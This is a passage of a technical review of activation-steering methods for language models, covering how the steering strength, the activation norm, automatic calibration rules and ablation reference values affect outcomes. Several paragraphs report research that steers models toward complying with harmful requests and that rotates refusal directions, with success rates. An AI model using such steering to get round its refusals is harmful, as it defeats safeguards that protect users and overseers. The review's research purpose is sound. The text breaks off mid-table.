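Aparin and Gaintseva compared six operations in seven Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. They used four datasets: TruthfulQA, two sets of film reviews for sentiment, and online comments for toxicity. For each model and dataset, they built one direction from 256 pairs of examples and used it for all six operations. They steered every token at a single layer, three quarters of the way through the network.

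Write γ for the concept score the researcher wants, r for the activation's norm and w for the unit vector that points along the part of h perpendicular to s. The six operations are:

| Operation | New activation | Keeps the norm | Same score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain addition | h + αs | No | No |
| Renormalized addition | h + αs, rescaled to norm r | Yes | No |
| Matched addition | h + αs, with α set for each token | No | Yes |
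| Spherical steering | r(γs + √(1 − γ²) w) | Yes | Yes |
| Fixed turn | h turned toward s by a set angle | Yes | No |
| Spherical with multiplier | βr(γs + √(1 − γ²) w) | Only if β = 1 | Yes |

For matched addition, a token with concept score c needs

α = r · (γ√(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²) − c).

Spherical steering here stops at a chosen concept score, whereas the method of You and colleagues covers a chosen fraction of the angle.

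Before steering, Aparin and Gaintseva tested whether an activation's norm carries information about the concept. They trained linear probes on raw activations, on activations scaled to unit norm, and on the norm alone. In Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, the accuracies for film-review sentiment were 92.5, 92.4 and 53.4 percent. Across all 28 combinations of model and dataset, scaling to unit norm changed accuracy by less than a percentage point, and probes on the norm alone scored between 45 and 58 percent, close to guessing. Linear probes can therefore read these concepts from direction alone. This does not show that the model itself ignores the norm. The directional information was also weak in some cases, such as TruthfulQA in Gemma 2 9B, where even probes on the raw activations reached only 58 percent.

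The same study provides evidence against the view that activations lie on a sphere. The norm of the last prompt token had a standard deviation of 6 to 9 percent of its mean in the Llama and Qwen models, but 53 percent in Gemma. An intervention that preserves the norm must therefore keep each token's own norm rather than move all tokens to a common one.

### What addition does to the norm

Matched addition and spherical steering give each token exactly the same direction and differ only in length. Addition leaves the part of h perpendicular to s untouched, at length r√(1 − c²). In the result, that part must make up a share √(1 − γ²) of the total, so the norm grows by the factor

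‖h′‖ / ‖h‖ = √(1 − c²) / √(1 − γ²).

Most activations start nearly at right angles to any given direction. With c = 0, the numbers are:

| Target score γ | Angle turned | Relative strength ρ of addition | Norm ratio after addition | Rest of the activation after strict preservation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 6° | 0.10 | 1.01 | 0.99 |
| 0.3 | 17° | 0.31 | 1.05 | 0.95 |
| 0.5 | 30° | 0.58 | 1.15 | 0.87 |
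| 0.7 | 44° | 0.98 | 1.40 | 0.71 |

Up to a score of 0.3, addition and rotation are almost the same operation, and the resulting norms differ by at most 5 percent. At 0.7, addition makes the activation 40 percent longer, while strictly preserving the norm shrinks the part of the activation outside the steering direction to 71 percent of its original length.

In the experiments, matched addition and spherical steering had similar effects on the task, perplexity and MMLU accuracy at low target scores. At high scores, spherical steering, which keeps the norm fixed, raised perplexity far more and reduced MMLU accuracy more than matched addition did, while its average effect on the task stayed comparable.

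### The norm multiplier

To vary length alone, Aparin and Gaintseva added the multiplier β to spherical steering. These are average perplexities on ordinary text, relative to the unsteered model, with the range of task improvement across the four multipliers in the last column:

| Target score γ | β = 0.9 | β = 1.0 | β = 1.1 | β = 1.2 | Task improvement, in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.11 | 1.12 | 0.8 to 2.0 |
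| 0.3 | 1.76 | 1.71 | 1.69 | 1.69 | 6.0 to 6.5 |
| 0.5 | 9.82 | 7.98 | 6.88 | 6.21 | 6.7 to 7.3 |
| 0.7 | 262.5 | 151.8 | 107.2 | 83.5 | 2.3 to 4.8 |

At a score of 0.7, raising the multiplier β from 1.0 to 1.2 cut perplexity about 1.8-fold, while the task metric stayed within about 2.5 points across all four multipliers. This is good evidence that length has an effect separate from angle. It is less useful as advice, because perplexity is still 83.5 times normal, which makes the model unusable, and the task metric improves less than it does at 0.3. At 0.3, most of the benefit is already available and the multiplier hardly changes anything.

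The largest model, Llama 3.1 70B, was more sensitive. Setting β = 1.2 reduced its relative perplexity from 1.96 to 1.78 at a score of 0.3, and from 19.2 to 11.2 at 0.5. The best multiplier at high scores may be above 1.2, the highest value tested, since matched addition at 0.7 implies a multiplier of about 1.4.

### Renormalizing a fixed addition

Aparin and Gaintseva also compared plain addition with renormalized addition, using one α for all tokens and tuning it to reach the desired average concept score. For any given token, both operations produce the same direction, so again only length differs. This time, their effects on the task and on perplexity were similar across most target scores. If length matters so much under spherical steering, restoring it here should have done more damage.

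The paper does not resolve this. Perhaps the multiplier matters only once the angle has badly disrupted the model. Renormalized addition and the fixed turn both preserve the norm, but at high target scores renormalized addition did much less damage, so it may not have disrupted the model enough for the multiplier to matter.

Aparin and Gaintseva attribute the gap between those two operations to how much each one turns different tokens. A single α turns long activations less than short ones, while a fixed turn rotates nearly all of them by the same angle. The first token may be an important case, though the study does not test it separately. Adding a vector of length 25 to a first token of norm 2,000 turns it by less than one degree, whereas a fixed turn could rotate it by 45 degrees. Many attention heads rely on that token to absorb attention that is not needed elsewhere.

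Calibration also depends on how concept scores are distributed across tokens. When the researchers matched only the average score, individual tokens still had widely different scores. Gemma needed a much wider search for α because of its activation norms, whereas an angle did not depend on those norms.

### How length can matter after normalization

Length can still matter in the residual stream because later layers add updates whose size does not depend on β, and these updates change the direction of a longer activation less. This explanation is an inference from the architecture, and Aparin and Gaintseva did not test it.

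Suppose a token starts with c = 0 and norm 1, and the later layers together add a vector of length 1 at right angles to everything already there. The final normalization then determines how much of the token's original content reaches the output:

| Intervention | Original content before later layers | Norm at the end | Share of original content in the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 1.41 | 0.71 |
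| Score 0.7, norm preserved | 0.71 | 1.41 | 0.50 |
| Score 0.7, β = 1.2 | 0.86 | 1.56 | 0.55 |
| Score 0.7, matched addition | 1.00 | 1.72 | 0.58 |

Strictly preserving the norm leaves the original content weakest compared with what later layers write, and a larger multiplier restores part of its share. A strongly steered activation may also make later layers produce unhelpful outputs, which have less influence on a longer vector. Neither effect makes much difference at a score of 0.3, where the original content has lost only 5 percent of its length.

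Aparin and Gaintseva offer a different hypothesis, that the norm sets how much information a token can represent. On this view, a strong concept forced into a fixed length leaves too little room for the context. They did not test this either. The two accounts may partly describe the same thing, but if the one based on later layers is right, β should matter less the closer the intervention is to the output, and it should have no effect after the last block, where only the final normalization remains. Their experiments cannot confirm this because they used only one layer per model.

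It also matters whether the change is made before or after normalization. Vu and Nguyen rotate the normalized copy that each sublayer receives, not the residual stream. Nothing rescales that copy before the sublayer uses it, so a 15 percent increase in its norm would reach the sublayer in full. Preserving the norm is therefore a safer default there than in the residual stream.

### Choosing what the rotation gives up

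A target norm and a target concept score still leave many possible activations. Spherical steering picks the one closest to the original, which shrinks the rest of the activation evenly. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, argue that some changes to the rest cost more than others. Their method, COAST, looks for the unit vector x that minimizes

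(x − u)ᵀ Σ (x − u), subject to ‖x‖ = 1 and s·x = γ,

and then restores the original norm. The matrix Σ is the average of hhᵀ over a set of reference activations. It makes a change along a direction expensive if ordinary activations have large projections on that direction. COAST starts at the spherical solution and moves downhill in small steps, keeping the norm and the concept score fixed. If changes in all directions cost the same, it stays where it started.

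A three-dimensional example shows the trade-off. Let s be the first axis, u = (0, 0.8, 0.6) and γ = 0.7, and let changes along the second axis be penalized ten times as heavily as changes along the third. The penalty along s is the same for every choice, so we can ignore it.

| Method | Result | Weighted cost |
|---|---|---|
| Spherical steering | (0.70, 0.57, 0.43) | 0.55 |
| COAST | (0.70, 0.68, 0.22) | 0.29 |

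COAST protects the expensive second entry and gives up more of the cheap third one.

In practice, COAST's gain over spherical steering was small. Nguyen and colleagues steered four models toward complying with harmful requests and averaged the results over a range of strengths. COAST raised the success rate in three models, by at most 2.1 points, and lowered it by 0.7 points in Qwen2.5 14B. Average accuracy on six general benchmarks changed by no more than 0.3 points. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that spherical steering did better in some cases because of imperfect optimization.

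The paper's larger gains are over addition and Angular Steering, so much of that advantage may come from spherical steering itself. Nguyen and colleagues report that Angular Steering succeeded less than 10 percent of the time in Gemma 2 9B, and suggest that a fixed plane makes it hard to reach a given concept score. The fixed plane cannot fully explain the low success rate, because Dang and Ngo got 67 percent in the same model, at the best angle, with the version of Angular Steering that rotates only activations aligned with refusal.

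To support their cost measure, Nguyen and colleagues report that it correlated strongly with lower accuracy on all six benchmarks in Qwen2.5 14B (r below −0.9). But their data points come from different steering strengths, and almost any measure that grows with strength would correlate with falling accuracy. A better test would hold the angle constant and vary only the rest of the activation.

Aparin and Gaintseva ran a test of that kind for another purpose. Starting from the spherical solution, they turned the rest of the activation by 0.2 radians (11 degrees) while keeping the norm and concept score fixed. Perplexity rose by 22 to 23 percent on average. The increase was largest (32 to 43 percent) for turns toward directions in which activations naturally vary a lot, and smallest (15 to 21 percent) for turns toward random directions. This supports the idea that changes along high-variance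 directions do more damage. Perplexity was lowest at the spherical solution in almost every case, which suggests that the solution is already hard to improve on. However, the study tried only a few directions, and COAST chooses its own for each activation.

COAST slowed generation by 0.9 to 4 percent compared with no steering, so it takes little extra compute to try once Σ is available. *One Token Can Be Enough* (2026) uses it alongside plain addition as one of two standard ways to steer.

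### When a second setting is worth having

For steering in the residual stream at concept scores up to about 0.3, one setting is enough. An angle or concept score is often a better setting than α, because it means the same thing for tokens and models with different norms. A researcher may want to leave out the first token, though, because a fixed target turns it as far as any other token.

A separate norm setting is worth testing at concept scores of about 0.5 or more, or somewhat lower in a very large model. The researcher can first choose the concept score with β = 1, then compare multipliers of 1.0, 1.1 and 1.2 at that score, without needing to search a full grid. Matched addition is a natural fourth candidate because it increases the norm automatically as the angle grows and has no extra setting to tune.

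Needing such a high score is a reason to examine the direction. In the averages above, going from 0.3 to 0.5 at β = 1.2 improved task performance by 1.3 points and raised perplexity from 1.7 to 6.2 times normal. The multiplier can reduce some of that damage, but like α, it cannot correct an error in the direction.

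## Setting the strength automatically

Choosing α by hand takes a new sweep for every vector, layer and model, and still gives a single value for all prompts. Many methods instead compute the strength from a signal: the quality of the output, the change in next-token probabilities, a classifier's output on the activation, the activation's position along the steering direction, or the number of tokens generated so far. These methods still require tuning, but of a different setting, such as a quality limit or a threshold, which is often easier to interpret than α. The signal also determines which errors a method can detect.

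### Searching under a quality limit

The most direct approach is to automate the sweep. Taimeskhanov and colleagues recommend, but do not test, a two-step search that suits this well. It first finds the strength at which the model degenerates, then the best strength below it. The first step takes little compute because a script can detect degeneration from the next-token probabilities, without a judge. Either a few tokens take nearly all the probability, or different prompts give the same distribution. The second step needs some measure of the concept, which makes it more informative than most of the alternatives below. If the search finds almost none of the concept at any permitted strength, that suggests a problem with the direction.

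*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He et al., 2026) uses automatic calibration to test AI agents as interpretability researchers. The agent receives a concept, such as Portuguese text, and must find the best matching feature among 131,072 in a sparse autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B IT. The benchmark then steers the model along the chosen feature's direction, at a strength calibrated on five held-out prompts to keep degeneration below a limit. A judge rates how strongly the output expresses the concept, from 0 to 4. The steering score is the gain over the better of two controls (no steering and a random direction of equal length), as a percentage of the maximum rating.

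Over 20 concepts, the best of ten agents scored 31.5 for steering, while features chosen by experts scored 57.8. The agents' features came much closer at distinguishing texts about the concept from other texts, with a best score of 92.9 against the experts' 98.9. Calibrating the strength evidently didn't make up for choosing a feature that responds to a concept but does little to produce it. Some of the steering gap could still be a scale error, because the experts' features kept preset strengths while the agents' features went through the calibration. With only five prompts, a strength that ruins one answer in five also has a 33 percent chance of ruining none of them.

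A search can also make a poor direction look better than it is if it optimizes the same measure that the researcher later reports. Becker, Chu and Lao (2026), in *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference*, draw several candidate strengths from a normal distribution whose mean and spread depend on the cosine between the steering vector and a vector for the prompt's concept. They compare the candidates by the change in logit difference, which is also one of the main measures in their results. Even if ten candidates differed only by chance, the best would on average look 1.5 standard deviations better than a typical one.

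New prompts would remove that advantage, but the result would still depend on one measure. A vector may shift the choice between two printed answers without changing the model's free-text answers, and a search on logit difference would still find a strength at which the vector looks successful. It is safer to choose the strength with one measure and judge the result with another.

### Measuring the change in the output

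KL divergence is an attractive signal for setting the strength because it needs neither a judge nor labels. However, some methods steer harder when steering would change the output a lot, while others steer less in that case.

Scalena, Sarti and Nissim (2024), in *Multi-property Steering of Large Language Models with Dynamic Activation Composition*, steer harder when the divergence is large. Their method sets a new strength for each generated token:

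1. Run the model once without steering and once with α = 2.
2. From each of the two distributions, take the most probable tokens up to a total probability such as 0.4. Pool these tokens and rescale both distributions so that each sums to 1 over the pool.
3. Set α to the KL divergence between the two rescaled distributions, or to 2 if the divergence is larger than 2.

Suppose the vector steers toward Italian and the pool contains one English and one Italian token. At the start of the answer, the unsteered model gives them probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and the steered model gives 0.1 and 0.9. The divergence is 1.76, so the steering is strong. A few words later the text is already Italian, and both models prefer the Italian token, with probabilities of 0.90 and 0.95. The divergence is now 0.02, so steering almost stops once it is no longer needed.

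Scalena and colleagues tested the dynamic method on Mistral 7B Instruct by steering simultaneously toward a language and toward unsafe or informal answers. The baselines were a constant strength, a declining strength and steering at the first step only, each with its best tested coefficients. In most cases, the dynamic method gave the best balance between the wanted properties and fluency. The strength usually fell sharply after the first few tokens.

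Their fluency measure is indirect. The unsteered model answers a prompt that contains examples of the property, and the measure is how much less predictable that answer is under the steered model. In one example, a constant strength of 4 produced nonsense in Italian and raised perplexity by 5.1, while steering only the first step produced fluent English and raised it by 26.8. The measure therefore partly favors output in the right language, so it doesn't cleanly separate fluency from the steering effect.

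The rule also depends only on how much the output changes, not on whether the change is correct. If a faulty vector turns the text into gibberish at α = 2, the divergence is large, so the rule sets a high strength.

### Choosing the largest strength under a KL cap

A KL cap limits the change instead. The researcher picks a limit ε, measures the divergence at several strengths and keeps the largest strength that stays within the limit. The grid below illustrates this with invented numbers. Each KL entry is the mean divergence per token on one prompt. The last two columns give trait scores from 0 to 100 for two vectors that happen to have the same divergences. Without steering, the trait score is 8.

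| α | Prompt A | Prompt B | Prompt C | Mean KL | Trait, vector 1 | Trait, vector 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 12 | 9 |
| 2 | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.13 | 0.08 | 27 | 8 |
| 3 | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.30 | 0.18 | 48 | 9 |
| 4 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 66 | 10 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.80 | 1.55 | 0.90 | 74 | 9 |

With ε = 0.20, the largest permitted strength on the grid is 3. Small divergences grow roughly with the square of α, so the exact limit should be near 3 · √(0.20/0.18) ≈ 3.2. Another run at 3.1 could confirm that.

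Averaging over prompts obscures a difference between them, since prompt C already reaches 0.30 at α = 3. If the cap has to hold for every prompt, the chosen strength on this grid drops to α = 2. If each prompt had its own strength, it would be about 4.6 for A and 2.5 for C.

The cap selects the same strength for both vectors, although vector 1 raises the trait score by 40 points and vector 2 by one. The KL columns don't show this difference. The cap limits the damage from a wrong direction, but detecting that the direction is wrong requires measuring the trait. The cap can also block a good intervention. Switching an answer from English to Italian changes nearly every token, so a cap suited to a slight change of tone would prevent it.

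### A closed-form KL bound

The grid requires one pass for each combination of prompt and strength. Azizi, Baghaei Potraghloo and Pedram (2025) replace the grid with a formula in *Activation Steering for Chain-of-Thought Compression*. They steer reasoning models toward shorter chains of thought, the working written before the answer. They derive the steering vector from 50 questions, each with a long chain written by the model itself and a concise one written by GPT-4o.

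The formula needs two numbers. A is the length of the change in the logits per unit of α, measured at α = 0, and L describes how quickly that rate changes as α grows. At strength α, the logits have moved by at most about

Aα + Lα²/2.

For any two next-token distributions, the KL divergence is at most a quarter of the squared distance between their logits. Setting this bound equal to ε, writing α = (A/L)x and dropping the highest power gives a cubic equation:

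x³ + x² = 4εL²/A⁴.

The permitted strength is then

α_max = (A/L) · x · (1 − x/4),

where the last factor compensates for the dropped term. If L is very small, the result is close to 2√ε/A. Azizi and colleagues set ε = 0.001, which lets the logits move by a total length of only 0.063.

The bound can be far too strict because it counts every logit equally. Suppose a vector raises all the logits in a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens by 1. The probabilities don't change, but the logit vector moves by √128,000, or about 358, so the formula would limit the strength to 0.0002.

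In another respect, the limit is too loose. Azizi and colleagues estimate A as the median over 50 activations, so about half of them are more sensitive than the formula assumes. Where the logits respond twice as strongly as the median, the bound on the divergence is about four times ε. The limit also applies to each token separately, so over a chain of 600 tokens, a divergence of 0.001 per token adds up to 0.6.

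In DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, steering shortened the chains by 67 percent on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and accuracy rose by 0.2 points. In QwQ-32B, it shortened them by 51 percent on the harder MATH500, and accuracy rose by 0.4 points. Both comparisons are with the unsteered model. These results show that the steering works, but not that the formula finds a good strength, which would require a comparison with a hand-tuned α.

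A more accurate approximation weights each logit change by the token's current probability. Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, use the fact that, for small changes,

KL ≈ ½ · (variance of the logit changes),

with the variance taken over tokens drawn from the unsteered distribution. If all logits rise equally, this variance is zero, as it should be. Entesari and colleagues add vectors just before the logits and optimize them separately for each prompt, to raise a reward while keeping this variance small. Their method reached the highest mean reward in six of seven combinations of model and task, in models with about 1 to 14 billion parameters. It can change the direction as well as the strength, because the reward provides information that KL lacks. The approximation holds only near zero, so it can fail at exactly the strengths where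 a cap matters most.

### Reading the activation with a probe

A probe can estimate from the activation whether a particular token needs steering. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Activation Steering*, train probes to distinguish truthful from untruthful answers. Each probe reads the output of one attention head and returns a number p between 0 and 1, with 1 meaning truthful. They then add

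α(1 − p + β)v

to the head's output, where α and β are constants that still have to be chosen. If β = 0.1, an activation with p = 0.9 gets a push of 0.2αv and one with p = 0.2 gets 0.9αv. With a positive β, the push never quite reaches zero.

On TruthfulQA, the method raised LLaMA-7B's score for written answers (truthfulness times informativeness) from 23.1 to 42.3, while the best fixed-strength steering baseline reached 31.6. The method also changed the output less than that baseline, with a KL divergence of 0.24 compared with 0.74. On multiple-choice questions, it barely beat the best fixed-strength method, with 28.8 percent correct compared with 28.7 percent.

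Adaptive strength explains only part of the gain, since Wang and colleagues also cluster the training questions and use a separate vector for each cluster. In a version with little training data, the method scored 39.1, compared with 39.5 for putting a few examples in the model's prompt and 46.6 for doing both.

*Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* isolates the benefit of deciding when to steer. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) uses a difference of means to make models say that they don't know an answer, either on every question or only where a probe detects a need. When the two versions had the same cost, the probe preserved more of the gain on questions that the models had answered wrongly and with low confidence:

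| Model family | Steering every question | Steering where the probe detects a need |
|---|---|---|
| Llama | 25 points | 29 points |
| Qwen | 12 points | 25 points |
| Gemma | 15 points | 17 points |

The benefit is large only in Qwen. The probe also separated uncertain from confident errors no better than the entropy of the first answer token, which measures how spread out the model's next-token probabilities are. Entropy needs no training, and some methods use it to set the strength directly. *Efficient Reasoning Exploration via State-Conditioned Latent Steering with Progress Guidance* (2026) steers a reasoning model only at transitions where entropy exceeds a threshold, and raises the strength from 0.5 just above the threshold to 1 at the highest entropy. High entropy shows that the model is unsure, but not which direction would help.

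### Declining to steer

Hedström, Amoukou and colleagues (2025), in *To Steer or Not to Steer?*, compute the smallest change that brings a probe's prediction down to a threshold. In Mechanistic Error Reduction with Abstention (MERA), the probe predicts the model's error, defined as 1 minus the probability of the correct answer. If w contains the probe's weights and τ is the threshold, the predicted error is w·h and the change is

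δ = ((τ − w·h) / ‖w‖²) · w if w·h > τ, and δ = 0 otherwise.

For example, let w = (0.06, 0.08), h = (5, 7.5) and τ = 0.4. The predicted error is 0.9, so the coefficient is −0.5/0.01 = −50 and the change is (−3, −4). The new activation, (2, 3.5), has a predicted error of exactly 0.4. An activation with a predicted error of 0.5 would need a change a fifth as long, and one at 0.3 would need none. MERA implementations should use this version of the rule, because a shorter version in the paper has a sign error that would leave the high-error activations alone and push the others up to the threshold.

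A second step checks whether steering helps at all:

1. Choose K candidate thresholds and measure how much each one changes the accuracy on N labelled examples that were not part of the probe's training data.
2. Keep only the thresholds whose gain is greater than √(log(2K/δ′) / (2N)), where δ′ is the accepted risk of a false positive.
3. Use the threshold with the largest gain. If none is left, don't steer.

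Hedström and colleagues set δ′ = 0.01. With ten thresholds, the required gain is 12 percentage points for 250 examples and 3 points for 5,000, so with a small calibration set MERA will usually reject a vector that truly improves accuracy by 5 points. The required gain may even need to be doubled, because the inequality behind it assumes scores between 0 and 1, whereas the change in accuracy on one example can be −1, 0 or 1.

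This second step can reject a useless direction because it uses the true answers rather than the probe's predictions. It doesn't show whether MERA rejected the direction because the direction is wrong, the candidate thresholds are badly placed or there are too few examples.

*Dynamically Scaled Activation Steering* (2025) compared MERA with a standard method that steers selected attention heads with a fixed strength. It measured how much general knowledge models kept, on MMLU, as steering made them less toxic. MERA always did better than the fixed-strength method. When that method used the paper's own adaptive scaling instead, it roughly matched MERA in Gemma 2 2B and clearly beat it in Qwen2.5 1.5B and 7B. *In-Distribution Steering* (2025) points out that MERA is designed mainly for tasks with known answers, and that its evaluation doesn't measure whether the text remains plausible.

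### When the probe shares the vector's fault

The probe is often trained on the same examples used to compute the steering vector. Sometimes the probe's own weights are the steering vector, as in MERA and the main experiments of Wang and colleagues. If the truthful answers in the training data are also longer than the untruthful ones, the steering vector will point partly toward long answers, and the probe's score will partly reflect length. As steering makes the answers longer, the score will rise whether or not they have become more truthful.

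A high probe score after steering is therefore poor evidence that the steering worked. *RAPTOR* (2026) sets the strength at each layer to the smallest value at which the probe assigns a probability of 0.9999 to the target concept. It reports how often the probe reaches this probability, but the strength was chosen to reach it. The target also requires a large change to the activation. Starting from a probability of 0.5, reaching 0.9999 takes a change 4.2 times as large as reaching 0.9. *RAPTOR* includes an option to skip any layer where the probe is inaccurate on validation data. This is a useful precaution against noisy probes, but it does not detect a probe that has learned the wrong property from biased examples.

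An accurate probe doesn't guarantee an effective steering direction either. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) cites earlier work in which steering failed once a model had committed to a line of reasoning, even though its activations still contained information about its uncertainty. In such cases, a rule that increases the strength until the probe's output reaches a target would do more damage without correcting the answer.

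### Moving to a target position

A fixed coefficient pushes every token equally far, including those already in the right place. Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, compare this with two rules that take the token's position into account. They train a classifier on averaged activations from 50 pairs of good and bad responses. Its weights give the direction s, and its decision boundary gives a threshold m on the projection p = s·h. If D is the distance between the two groups' average projections, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation for the good group, the three rules add

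- fixed coefficient: αDs to every token;
- target projection: (μ + ασ − p)s, but only if p < m;
- mirror projection: 2α(m − p)s, but only if p < m.

With invented averages of 2 for the bad group and 10 for the good group, and a boundary at 6, the rules move four tokens as follows:

| Projection before | Fixed, α = 1 | Target, α = 0 | Mirror, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
| 5 | 13 | 10 | 7 |
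| 7 | 15 | 7 | 7 |
| 10 | 18 | 10 | 10 |

The fixed coefficient moves the last token far past the good group's average, although that token needed no correction. The target rule moves the second token by 5 and does not move the third, so a small difference near the boundary can have a large effect. The mirror rule avoids this jump because it barely moves tokens just below the boundary.

Herbster and colleagues tested the rules on Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen3.6 27B. System prompts told the models either to conceal a mistake or to be dismissive toward someone in distress, and steering had to restore honesty or compassion. For each rule, they swept the layer, α and the choice of tokens, then chose the setting with the highest trait score among those that retained at least 90 percent of a normally prompted model's coherence.

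In Llama, all three rules performed similarly on single answers, with honesty scores of about 62 to 77 out of 100, compassion scores of about 71 to 78, and coherence between 87 and 95. The rules differed most clearly in their side effects. The fixed coefficient lowered scores on general capability tests the most and the mirror rule the least, while the target rule lowered them only when steering Llama toward honesty. In conversations of 5 to 10 turns, the fixed coefficient also made the models repeat themselves much more.

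The two position-based rules leave good tokens alone and adjust the size of each correction, while the fixed coefficient does neither, so either difference or both could explain their advantage. Testing a fixed coefficient with the same threshold would separate the two effects. All three rules also use the same direction, and one classifier supplies both the direction and the threshold. A token's position shows how far it is from the good examples along s, but not whether s represents honesty or something that accompanied honesty in the training pairs.

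The target can also be an angle. *PIXEL* (Yu, Li and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest strength that raises the concept score at a chosen position to a target. It uses the formula for matched addition from the comparison of angle and norm, except that the strength is zero if the score is already high enough. The paper describes the method as free of global tuning, but someone still has to choose the target score. Its guarantee that each steered activation will reach that score follows directly from the formula and doesn't extend to the model's behaviour.

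### Scheduling the strength over tokens

A schedule sets the strength by token position alone. The declining schedule that Scalena and colleagues tested starts at α_max and falls in a straight line to zero over M generation steps:

αᵢ = α_max · (1 − (i − 1)/(M − 1)).

The schedule preserved the steering effect with lower perplexity than a constant strength of α_max. But its average strength is only half of α_max, so some of the improvement may come from steering less. A fairer comparison would match the average strength or the size of the effect.

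Steering only the first step mostly failed in their experiments, particularly for language. In one case, the vector made the model begin its answer with *Due*, the Italian word for "two". The model then treated this as the English word "due" and continued in English.

The results for Prefix Steering are more favourable to brief interventions. In *One Token Can Be Enough*, the method steers from the last prompt token and stops after a short span, sometimes after that single token. Across four models and five tasks, this often kept much of the behavioural effect of steering every token and preserved more general capability. Its balance of the two was competitive with prompting and with rules that adapt the strength, and better in some settings. The effect could also last long after steering stopped. The method still controlled the format of a final answer after the model had written out its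 reasoning.

Steering one token can continue to affect later tokens because they attend to it. Each earlier token supplies a key, which determines how much attention it receives, and a value, which is the information it passes on. Steering changes both. *One Token Can Be Enough* proves that, under certain conditions, changing one existing token can give an attention head the same output as adding a word to the prompt. The proof holds the other activations fixed and considers one layer at a time, so it doesn't show that steering can replace a prompt in the whole model.

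The disagreement about first-step steering may come from differences in models, tasks and methods. Scalena and colleagues add vectors to the outputs of all attention heads in one model. Prefix Steering treats the length of the span as a second setting, so if one token isn't enough, a researcher can either extend the span or raise the strength at that token. Neither setting gives feedback during generation, so a schedule can't be adjusted when the steering has failed, has already succeeded or has damaged the text. A short schedule does limit how long a bad vector can do direct harm.

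### The cost of automatic calibration

The approaches differ greatly in how much computation they need. The table assumes 100 prompts, 200-token answers and, for methods that need a grid, eight candidate strengths. It excludes the computation needed to build the steering vector.

| Approach | Before use | Extra work during generation |
|---|---|---|
| Search under a quality limit | 160,000 generated tokens, plus judging | None |
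| KL cap on fixed texts | 900 passes, each over a whole text | None |
| Closed-form KL bound | First and second derivatives at 50 activations | None |
| Dynamic Activation Composition | None | Two more passes per token for one property, three for two |
| Probe or target position | One pass per training example, plus tuning | One dot product per activation checked |
| MERA's calibration | One run per example and threshold | One dot product per activation checked |
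| Prefix Steering | A search over strength and span | None |

The KL grid is much faster than the search because the model can process all the tokens of an existing text in one pass, while generation takes a pass for every token. But fixed texts don't show how errors build up when the model continues from its own steered output. A sensible compromise is to use the KL grid to rule out strengths that are clearly too high, then generate and judge full answers only at the two or three that remain.

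## Setting the size of ablations and patches

Directional ablation and activation patching have no coefficient, but their size still depends on what the researcher chooses. In ablation, the researcher chooses the value that replaces the removed component, and in patching, the donor run.

### The reference point

The usual formula for directional ablation sets the projection p = s·h to zero. A more general version sets it to a reference value m:

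h ← h − (p − m)s

Replacing an activation's projection p with a reference value m moves the activation by |p − m|. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) uses the mean projection as the reference in one test, so the ablation removes only the activation's deviation from the mean.

Suppose a direction separates sentences with singular subjects from those with plural subjects, and the natural mean projection is 6. These are invented projections for four sentences:

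| Subject | Projection | Change, removal to zero | Change, removal to the mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singular | 4 | −4 | +2 |
| Singular | 5 | −5 | +1 |
| Plural | 7 | −7 | −1 |
| Plural | 8 | −8 | −2 |

The activation with a projection of 7 moves by 7 when the projection is set to zero and by 1 when it is set to the mean. If the activation's norm is 25, the relative strength ρ is 0.28 in the first case and 0.04 in the second. Both versions delete the information about grammatical number, because all four sentences end up with the same projection. But zero is further toward the singular end than any of the natural values. Later layers may therefore respond as if every subject were strongly singular, and a researcher would then measure the effect of false information as well as missing information.

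A multiplier cannot fix this. If the researcher removes only a share λ of each projection, moving 7 to 6 requires λ = 1/7, while moving 4 to 6 requires λ = −1/2. The best shared value, about 0.06, leaves a mean squared distance of 2.34 from the target, compared with 2.5 for no intervention and 36 for full removal. The direction is right, but no strength removes the error, because full ablation leaves every input short of the target by the same offset of 6. Adding the constant vector 6s after the ablation removes this offset.

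The mean also depends on the reference prompts. If nine tenths of them had plural subjects, the mean projection in this example would be 7.2 instead of 6, and the "neutral" value would be close to that of an ordinary plural prompt. Researchers who ablate to a mean should therefore describe the reference prompts they used.

### Zero, mean, resample and optimal ablation

The same choice arises when a researcher ablates a whole component, such as an attention head. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) points out that there is no reason to expect zero to be a neutral value, even though replacing a component's output with zeros seems like the natural way to switch it off. To see why, suppose a researcher subtracts a head's average output from everything it writes and adds that average back as a constant bias in the same layer. The model computes exactly what it did before, but zeroing the head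 in the new version is the same as setting it to its mean in the old one.

Li and Janson distinguish two ways a replacement can do damage. Deletion removes information about the input that later layers depend on, and spoofing inserts information that is wrong or conflicts with the rest of the computation. To measure a component's importance, a researcher should measure deletion with as little spoofing as possible. Their solution, optimal ablation, uses gradient descent, starting from the mean, to search for the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions closest to the original ones.

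The table compares the methods on indirect object identification (IOI), a standard grammatical test. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", GPT-2 small should continue with "John". The third column shows how much each method changed the predictions for the median component, relative to optimal ablation. The last column shows how well each method's ranking of components agreed with the ranking from counterfactual ablation, which takes the replacement activation from the same sentence with different names.

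| Method | Replacement | Damage relative to optimal | Rank correlation with counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | Zeros | 9.0 | 0.59 |
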